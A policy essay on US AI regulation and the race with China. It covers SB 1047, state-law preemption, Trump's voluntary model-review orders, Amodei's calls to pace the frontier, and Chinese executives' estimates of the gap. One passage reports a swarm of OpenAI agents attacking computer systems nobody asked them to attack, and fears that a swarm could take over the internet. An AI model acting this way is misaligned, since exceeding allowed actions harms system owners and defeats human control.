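The Trump administration has not settled on one of these views. Sriram Krishnan, who Fortune (2025) says produced the AI Action Plan with Sacks, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defines victory as a world that runs on American technology, yet *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes him as seeing a "potentially existential race" with China. A contest over market share is not existential for the United States. Officials who doubt that AGI is close need another reason, perhaps a military one, why gaining a few months should outweigh public safety. That reason would have to be specific enough to weigh against a particular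 rule.

Abiri rejects the premise over every time horizon. He expects deregulation to make misinformation and hacking easier in the near term, a little later to spread the means to make biological weapons, and eventually to leave countries with AGI that they cannot control. He is probably too confident that regulation would prevent these things, since a rule can fail or target the wrong danger. Still, national security is a reason to compare particular rules by the harms they prevent and the burdens they impose, which executives who use the China argument rarely do.

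### From Facebook to California's SB 1047

In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer contrasts this warning with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, when he was courting the Chinese government.

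Zuckerberg may well have been right about facial recognition, since China's government was eager to buy it. But a democracy might reasonably choose to lag in technology for identifying its citizens' faces. He also did not explain in that remark how Facebook had lost control of its users' data.

Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, made the same argument in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, mainly because it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses.

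Some good objections to SB 1047 had nothing to do with China. Amodei wrote two public letters about the bill and had mixed feelings, because he doubted that anyone could yet write rules that targeted the right dangers. An objection like his can lead to a better bill, but the website's warning could apply to any version, since every safety test takes time.

### OpenAI's requests in March 2025

When the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent a document that mentions China more than 30 times. According to Transformer, it invokes China in every policy proposal, from data centers to the government's use of AI. Abiri quotes the document's warning about a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's submission was milder but also described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

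OpenAI extended the argument to copyright. It wanted American companies to be free to train models on copyrighted works without permission. It argued that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked, so American companies would lose the race if they could not do the same.

This argument has some merit. A company that had to negotiate with millions of authors might wait years for its data, while China kept going. But the government could let companies use the works and require them to pay into a common fund, which would cost them money but hardly delay them. The dispute is largely about how AI companies and authors should divide the profits, and the comparison with China favors the companies without showing what division would be fair. OpenAI had itself complained only two months earlier that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

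### The campaign against state laws

OpenAI's submission also asked for federal preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri notes that supporters warned America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. A Senate committee then proposed a milder version, which would have denied money from a $500 million broadband program to states that enforced AI regulations. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

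The administration continued to discourage state AI rules in its Action Plan, and Trump later signed an executive order threatening states that passed regulations the White House did not want. OpenAI has since changed its approach, and in May 2026 it was pushing for state regulation with the White House's permission, people with knowledge of the matter told Semafor.

Companies can make a reasonable case for one national rule without mentioning China. If fifty states each require a different safety report, companies will have to write fifty reports without making anyone much safer. But the House moratorium would have suspended the state rules without replacing them with a federal one. To defend that, its supporters needed to argue that less regulation was good in itself, and they could present that argument as patriotic by citing the race with China.

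The industry also took this message to voters. In 2025 the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran Facebook and television advertisements about an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". That August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also started two super PACs, one of them focused on California.

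Under Leading the Future's wording, wanting AI companies to test their models could easily count as supporting a policy that helps China, though a candidate who holds that position probably does not see it that way. The committee can therefore use the same slogan against a ban on data centers, which could do real damage to American AI, and a modest reporting rule, which would do very little harm.

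### The order Trump did not sign

On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign the executive order that included the 90-day reviews. The White House had drafted it after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Treasury Department would have had a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws.

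The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, had caused confusion the week before by suggesting a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve new medicines. The White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him.

Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the voluntary testing, and a source told Semafor the same about OpenAI. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, still attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it.

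Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks told the president that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and slow down new models, and warned that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Trump called off the ceremony for the order when technology executives were already traveling to Washington for it.

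Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

Semafor's sources said Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order. Musk denied it. All accounts of these calls come from unnamed people, so it is hard to know whose call mattered most, or whether Trump needed much persuading.

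One of Axios's sources said Trump delayed the order mainly because he "just hates regulation", and called the order "just something doomers wanted", a dismissive term for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone with that opinion of the order had no obvious motive to play down the China argument. If the source is right, Trump would probably have disliked the order even if China had no AI industry, and China was the best reason to give in public.

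Other people in the industry had more practical objections. One asked what the Treasury knew about security flaws in AI models, when other agencies normally handle such work. It was also unclear whether companies could share a model with allied governments for their own safety tests during the 90 days. Officials could have fixed both problems by editing the order, so Trump didn't need to abandon it over them.

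Trump also disagreed with many of his own voters. More than 60 of his prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threatened national security.

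#### What followed

On June 2, less than two weeks later, Trump signed a scaled-back version. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes reviews of up to a month before a model's public release. Participation remained voluntary, and the order again ruled out mandatory licensing. By Sacks's figures, the maximum delay was now between a ninth and a sixth of the lead, down from between a third and a half.

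Trump may have been defending the US lead over China in May, but he was apparently willing to risk a month of it when he signed the order in June. Six days after the signing, Sacks argued on Fox Business against an "FDA for AI", which the order did not create.

Sacks's worry about what a later president might do is more reasonable. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order sets up classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a review period managed by the government, the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says the voluntary system could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. A future government that wanted compulsory testing would already have much of the system it needed. Whether that is a danger or an advantage depends on whether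 compulsory testing is a good idea, which is only partly a question of the size of America's lead.

The government was also restricting models without any rule. Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, on national security grounds. The government did not look as closely at the expansion of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. For a company in a hurry, a published 30-day limit may be better than a restriction the White House imposes by private phone call, with no time limit.

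### Slowing down without losing the lead

Some American executives want more oversight and also want to beat China. In the June 2026 essay where he asked for tighter chip controls, Amodei proposed that outside experts test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane. A month earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called it essential for America and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

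Some of the industry's employees also wanted a slower pace. By July 28, 1,134 had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to a copy of the list of signatories that a GitHub user saved (akrolsmir, 2026). On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026).

Within days, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for a slowdown. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

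He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside their offices with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify it. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

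#### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. That is longer than the lead Sacks describes. If China is six to nine months behind America, and only American companies delay reaching a dangerous level of AI by a year, China gets there three to six months before them.

So Amodei's plan works only if something slows China too, or if the lead is much longer than Sacks thinks. Amodei relies mainly on chip controls. If they fail, China catches up during every month American companies spend on safety. An agreement with Beijing would solve the problem more directly but is harder to reach. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic itself has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and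 check on each other.

America could also slow down by itself. The newsletter post *America First*, by mtslive, questions whether China could overtake the United States, since only one country can currently produce a frontier model. If Chinese labs depend on learning from American models, they might slow down when American labs do. But they might also keep advancing, though more slowly, once they had nobody left to copy, so slowing down would be a large risk for America.

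#### The waiver and the lawsuit

American antitrust law is another obstacle to slowing down. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, because customers may get worse products as a result. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold certain safety conversations. He wrote that governments would only have to permit these conversations, not take part in them.

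Altman replied within a day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk posted "Dario is right", though his reported call to Trump in May had helped stop a voluntary review.

Two days after Amodei's request, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

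On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege an illegal agreement to slow down competing products and ask for triple damages. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on what the executives said in public and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky.

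The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, so the companies could lose even if their concerns are sincere. They could also win, because publicly agreeing that something is a good idea is not necessarily a contract to do it. Either way, the suit makes it harder to claim that only China prevents American companies from slowing down.

The White House preferred a voluntary accord to a waiver. On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed one covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although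 his government had just agreed with Beijing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Law360 reported that his administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep smaller competitors out. Some critics of the industry agreed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning.

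#### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

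This power is much narrower than the one Amodei's comparison with the FAA had suggested in June, since the FAA can ground a plane without first proving in court that it is about to crash. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, including several that Anthropic had helped to pass. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Amodei set out a new list of principles the following month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Besides testing, audits and evaluators inside companies, he wanted a legal speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also still wanted export controls against China and coordination with it on safety.

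## How Chinese AI leaders describe the gap

David Sacks estimated the US lead at six to nine months, but the best-known Chinese estimate is longer. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng reportedly told DeepSeek's investors that the company was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because it had too few chips. Other prominent Chinese figures put the gap at two or three months.

### Liang's figures in 2024

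Liang had already quantified the gap in an interview published in July 2024, six months before R1 made him famous. It was published by a sub-brand of the Chinese business site 36Kr and appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. DeepSeek had just started a price war by releasing V2, a model that cost about a seventieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The interviewer asked why DeepSeek had designed its own architecture when most Chinese companies copied that of Llama, Meta's open model.

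Liang replied that Llama's design was itself about two generations behind the best. He then estimated how inefficient Chinese models were. Because of their structure and the way developers trained them, the best Chinese models might need twice the computing power of the best foreign ones to reach the same result. They might also need twice as much training data, and processing twice the data doubles the computing again:

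2 × 2 = 4.

The two factors multiply because the total compute is the compute needed to learn from each page of text times the number of pages. By Liang's estimate, a Chinese company would therefore need four times as much compute as an American company to train an equally good model at the same time. Liang hedged both numbers, and outsiders couldn't check them because American labs keep most of their training figures secret.

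Engineers can close a gap like that with better designs, as Liang said DeepSeek was trying to do, but they can't do much about export law. Asked whether he planned to raise funds, he said money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Each handicap made the other worse, since a company that needs four times as many chips suffers more when it can't buy them.

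### The leaked investor call

By May 2026 Liang was raising money after all. DeepSeek's first outside funding round brought in more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which he contributed 20 billion. That month he spoke to investors online for 3 hours and 44 minutes, including about an hour of questions. A transcript began circulating on the Chinese internet on the night of July 22, and newspapers reported on it the next day.

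DeepSeek has not authenticated the leaked record of Liang Wenfeng's closed-door meeting. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng talk about in his closed-door meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes?"), report that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the record, but the company did not answer their questions. Three months later the company had still not confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). DeepSeek evidently took the leak seriously, since it suspended its second funding round afterward, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*. The record is probably genuine in substance, but Liang may not have used exactly these words.

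He was trying to persuade investors, and a founder who wants money for chips has a reason to say that chips are all he lacks. But telling investors that his company was more than a year behind would not obviously make it look good.

#### How far behind, and why

"The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," Liang said, according to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He thought there was almost no gap in people. He traced every difference he saw, including those in talent, model capabilities and how people used the models, to computing power. Presumably he meant that researchers learn by running experiments, and that those with fewer chips can run fewer of them.

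News reports disagree about the lag Liang gave. Zhang reports 12 to 18 months, while Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports six to 18 and applies it to China's whole AI industry. They probably differ because Liang gave several figures together. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese selection of highlights from the call, he says DeepSeek is perhaps 12 months behind, or 12 to 18, or six to 12. He then sums this up as being two years behind while using a twentieth of America's computing power. He seems to be thinking aloud, so 12 to 18 months is better read as a rough estimate than as a measurement.

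Liang wanted to cut the lag to six months and then three. In the Chinese text, he hopes to do this with "a fraction" of American compute, and the Chinese phrase suggests something like a third or a fifth. That is still much less than the Americans would have, but well over a twentieth. His target therefore seems to assume that DeepSeek gets more chips. English reports that mention only the three to six months make it sound more like a promise to narrow the gap through ingenuity.

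#### The chips and the missing big model

Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. If so, the company had worked with the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 until that spring.

This is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 Hopper chips that Amodei credited DeepSeek with in January 2025. That number comes from a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, and it may have included chips belonging to High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. Some of the chips may also have been weaker models that count for less when converted into equivalents. Or Liang may have left something out. But if his number is right, DeepSeek built R1 with far fewer chips than Amodei thought, and R1 is stronger evidence that a company can accomplish a lot with very little computing power.

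Liang also explained what his company couldn't do. A modern large model typically uses only some of its parameters for each word it reads or writes, and these *active parameters* largely determine how much computing each word takes. He thought the largest models in the world had about 800 billion of them, while the largest Chinese ones had tens of billions, roughly a tenfold gap. (American labs don't usually publish such numbers, so the 800 billion is his estimate.)

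He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s to train a model that size, not counting chips for research, and could not afford this even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. That is a million yuan, or about $148,000, per GB300, so he must have been including much more than the normal price of a chip. He added that DeepSeek could not afford to use the machines even if it could assemble them.

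Money was not the problem in 2024, but the largest models then became so much more expensive that a $7.4 billion round was not enough in 2026. Chips were still hard to get. Liang told investors that ideally he would spend the whole sum within six months, because Nvidia cards were better to own than cash.

He thought that making models bigger still improved them. He said that when people in Silicon Valley say scaling has reached its limit, they are describing their own situation, and that China is nowhere near that point. DeepSeek made its models as large as its compute allowed.

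### Four times as much, or a twentieth?

Liang's two ratios seem to contradict each other. In 2024 he said Chinese companies needed four times as much compute as American ones to get the same result, but in 2026 he said DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with a twentieth of the compute.

The two figures differ because of when the models were trained. The fourfold figure measures efficiency by comparing models that companies train at the same time. The twentyfold figure compares an American model with a DeepSeek model that catches up with it a year or more later, when everyone has learned to train such a model more cheaply.

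Amodei's guess from January 2025, that the cost of any given level of AI ability falls by about three quarters a year, gives a rough idea of how much the delay is worth. After 12 months the same result costs a quarter as much, and after 18 months an eighth. Dividing these savings out of Liang's twenty leaves

20 ÷ 4 = 5, or 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5.

On these numbers, DeepSeek is between two and a half and five times as efficient as a typical company would be at the same date. If the lag is two years, as Liang also said, waiting explains a factor of 16, and almost none of the efficiency comes from DeepSeek's own work. These estimates depend on Amodei's guess, and Liang may have been comparing whole companies' computing power instead of single training runs. Still, much of the low cost that Chinese models are known for could come from being developed later than American ones.

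The fourfold handicap described Chinese models in 2024, so it would also be a mistake to multiply the two ratios and conclude that DeepSeek has an eightieth of America's effective compute. By 2026 Liang thought Chinese companies had a lasting cost advantage, because American companies didn't have to save chips and so had never learned to. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asian technology, translates this exchange and others from the question session.

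### Sober voices in Beijing

Chinese AI leaders had said similar things in public. On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, which had just listed its shares, held a summit in Beijing for people who build large models. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the discussion.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said some people were excited because China's open models seemed to have overtaken America's. But "our gap might still be widening," he said, because most American models were closed. He said Chinese companies were competing in open source "to make ourselves feel good". He seems to mean that China leads among open models, which don't include America's best.

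Later the moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question because one isn't supposed to be discouraging on such an occasion. Pressed for a number, he said 20%, and that even this was "already very optimistic". *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* (Liu) instead gives his answer as "Below 20 percent".

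Lin's main reason was compute. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much as China, a range that includes Liang's figure of 20 times. He was more worried about how companies used it. He said OpenAI and others put huge amounts of compute into research on next-generation models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve existing customers.

This makes the gap in research compute wider than the gap in chips. Suppose an American company has ten times the compute of a Chinese one and spends half of it on research, while the Chinese company can spare only a tenth of its own. The American company then has 50 times as much compute for research. These shares are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A Chinese lab could therefore keep matching recent models while falling further behind in developing the next ones. Tang's remark would then be compatible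 with the good Chinese benchmark scores.

Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI and become Tencent's principal AI researcher, was more optimistic than some others on the panel. He thought the probability was "quite high". Once someone shows that something can be done, he said, Chinese engineers copy it quickly and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. But he said China would need more people willing to take big risks, business customers willing to pay, and its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.

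#### Chips or caution?

Yao's last condition points to a different explanation from Liang's. He said Chinese researchers preferred safe problems, such as training methods others had already proved, over open ones, such as how a model could keep learning after training. He also mentioned that OpenAI had started on some of this work in 2022 and Chinese teams in 2023. Lin agreed that Americans were bolder with their money. Tang admitted a gap in research, especially in companies' AI labs, though he thought younger Chinese researchers were braver than his generation.

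If they are right, giving Chinese labs more chips would help less than Liang suggests. The explanations overlap, since a lab with 100,000 spare chips can be bold more easily than a lab with none. Lin also saw some advantages in being poor, because it forces engineers to fit software to hardware carefully, while rich labs waste GPUs on models that turn out to be useless.

Liang's answers to investors don't fully support his claim that compute explains everything. One weakness he described was *data annotation*, in which skilled people write and grade the examples a model learns from after its basic training. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. American companies had started earlier, and Chinese companies had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. At first he blamed the cost, because DeepSeek could not afford annotation on an American scale. Two questions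 later he said the limit was time, rather than money or chips. He expected China to largely solve the problem within a year.

It should eventually become clearer how much of the gap is due to chips as Chinese companies get more of them. If most of DeepSeek's computing power really arrived in the spring of 2026, its models should have improved noticeably afterward. The success of V4.1 Flash, released that September, fits this prediction, but it would also fit Liang's claim about annotation, because the company had several more months to work on that too.

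#### Fifty out of 100

Yan Junjie of MiniMax made the most recent complaint about compute. At the company's open day in Shanghai on December 6, 2026, he gave its new model, M4, a score of 50 out of 100. He said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

Few American chief executives would give a new flagship model such a low score. But Yan did not say what a score of 100 would mean, or how far MiniMax was behind anyone. He also promised a stronger version soon, and a low score for the current model leaves room to show improvement. His remark is good evidence of what he thinks is holding MiniMax back, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

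Yan also announced that his team, short of chips, had redesigned everything from the model to the hardware setup. M4 includes only about 0.2% of the data in certain calculations, and it uses solid-state drives, normally just for storage, directly in computation. He said these changes had made M4's overall efficiency 55 times what it was two months earlier. That figure compares MiniMax with itself, so it isn't comparable to Liang's fourfold or twentyfold figures, but it is another example of engineers making up for missing chips.

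### Leaders who think the gap is small

Other Chinese leaders sound much more confident. In June 2026 Chi Zhang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's business with the finance industry, told a summit held by Hong Kong's stock exchange that China was only "100 days behind" in frontier models, though it still lagged in computing power. Alibaba owns the newspaper that reported his remarks (Shen, 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*).

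Chi Zhang and Justin Lin, who worked for the same group, were answering different questions. Their answers are compatible because a company can stay 100 days behind for years without ever taking the lead. Their jobs may also have influenced what they said. Chi Zhang sells cloud services to banks, which want to hear that the product is nearly as good as the American one. Lin built the models and was short of chips.

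Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, is even more optimistic. He says China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and is now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. Liang, whose breakthrough supposedly narrowed the gap, gave a figure at least four times as large. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy for information technology, calls Chinese models "broadly comparable" with foreign ones in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese. Zhang's and Yu's comments appear in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by China Daily, a state newspaper with an incentive to report good news about China.

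According to 凤凰网科技, even Liang thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones within the year, but he added that this still would not be AGI.

### What outsiders measure

Most outside estimates fall between Zhang Yaqin's and Liang's. Nearly all of them compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. This is a fair substitute because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out any closed Chinese model that might be better.

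Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open model trails closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By December 3, the best open model was 93 days behind.

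By the same method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its release frightened Silicon Valley, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so the lag of the leading Chinese open models has shrunk. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3.

The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, using its own general index. In October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to 10 months through most of 2025.

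Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The estimate is based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For closed models, that length doubles every five and a half months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can.

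The table below arranges the estimates from the shortest lag to the longest and includes Sacks's for comparison.

| Who | When | Lag | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Yaqin | October 2026 | 2–3 months | Chinese models in general |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months | Best open-weight model, many tests |
| Chi Zhang | June 2026 | 100 days | Chinese frontier models |
| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | 4 months | Open-weight models, general index |
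| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Open-weight models, length of tasks |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months | Two Chinese open-weight models, hacking |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Open-weight models, hacking |
| Sacks | June 2026 | 6–9 months | China in general |
| Liang | May 2026 | 12–18 months | DeepSeek, or perhaps China |

Sacks, who warns that America could lose the race, thinks the gap is smaller than Liang does. Most of the outside measures suggest that it is about as small as Sacks says, or smaller.

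### Why the measures disagree

In October, China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about 3% in performance, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. This is the smallest figure for the gap, but it isn't in the table because it is a percentage difference in test scores, which doesn't convert neatly into months.

A percentage gap in scores doesn't correspond to a fixed lag in time. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, 8% lower, and was 93 days behind. Ergo had 323, 12% lower, and was 177 days behind. Ergo's score gap was about one and a half times Kimi's, but its time lag was nearly twice as long, because closed models had taken almost three months to get from Ergo's level to Kimi's. A 3% gap could mean a lag of a few weeks if the leaders are improving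 quickly, or half a year if the test has become so easy that all the models score near the top.

The date of the measurement also matters. On Raschka's count, the lag grows by a day every day, even if nobody does anything, until another good open model appears, and then it drops. This is what Mozilla means when it says the gap "resets every release cycle". About the same model, Moonshot could truthfully have said two months in early November, and a critic could have said three months in early December. Liang made his estimate in May, before Kimi K3 or V4.1 Flash came out, so some of his pessimism may be out of date.

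The gap varies by skill. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in his newsletter Interconnects that a composite score can conceal one test on which a model does dramatically worse. He expects open models to stay close in coding, because they can learn from plenty of public code and a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI and AISI both find a longer gap in hacking than the general indexes suggest, so the three-month figure understates the gap that matters to a government worried about attacks on its power grid.

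Developers can also prepare for a test whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on those whose questions are secret. Either developers of open models aim more at well-known tests, or the secret tests measure things these models do badly. In both cases, a ranking based on public tests would overstate the models' abilities.

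Older benchmarks can also make a gap seem to close just as the leader starts improving at something else. SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on the benchmarks of their time, setting the best result of each era at 100. On that scale, DeepSeek's V3 scored about 94 in December 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o about 95. But OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models, and the older tests weren't designed to measure what these could do.

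The outside measures here cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Chinese companies may also have better unreleased models, but those that publish their best work soon after finishing it hold less back. If American labs keep their strongest models private for several months, the real gap is about that much longer than three months, which is closer to Liang's estimate.

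But Liang could not see inside OpenAI or Anthropic either, and he has never used their best models, so his estimate of 12 to 18 months is an informed guess.

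## Self-reliance and catching up in Chinese executives' words

Liang Wenfeng blames DeepSeek's lag on a shortage of chips. He has no control over American export law, but Chinese companies can try to make more of what they need at home. *Self-reliance* is the Chinese government's aim of producing key technologies, above all chips, domestically so that no foreign government can cut off the supply.

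The government pursues this aim largely by finding customers for Chinese chipmakers. As Yu explains in *China's Approach to AI* (2026), the government uses procurement mandates and tax breaks, and informally steers state-linked cloud companies away from Nvidia. This guarantees a minimum level of demand for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, although the most advanced work is still done mostly on imported chips.

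Chinese executives mean different things when they talk about self-reliance and catching up. Some compete with Nvidia and want to replace American chips, so that Chinese developers could keep working even if every foreign shipment stopped. Others want to match American models, and they measure their progress by how many months they are behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Liang also wants Chinese labs to move from copying to original research. He names no particular rival for this goal and judges a lab's success by whether other people use its ideas.

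These aims can conflict. A company that wants the best possible model next spring should buy Nvidia chips if it can, but one that wants China to have an independent chip industry should buy from Huawei and accept a slower start. A lab that tries unproven ideas will waste some compute it could have used to catch up.

### Ren Zhengfei in the *People's Daily*

In June 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, put an interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, on its front page. Schneider (2025) translates it with comments in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*. The reporters asked Ren about a recent American warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate export controls.

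Ren replied that the Americans had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. Its individual chips were still a generation behind America's, he said, but Huawei made up for this by using mathematics and joining many chips into clusters. He thought foreigners couldn't strangle China's software, and that the real bottlenecks were education and the supply of talent.

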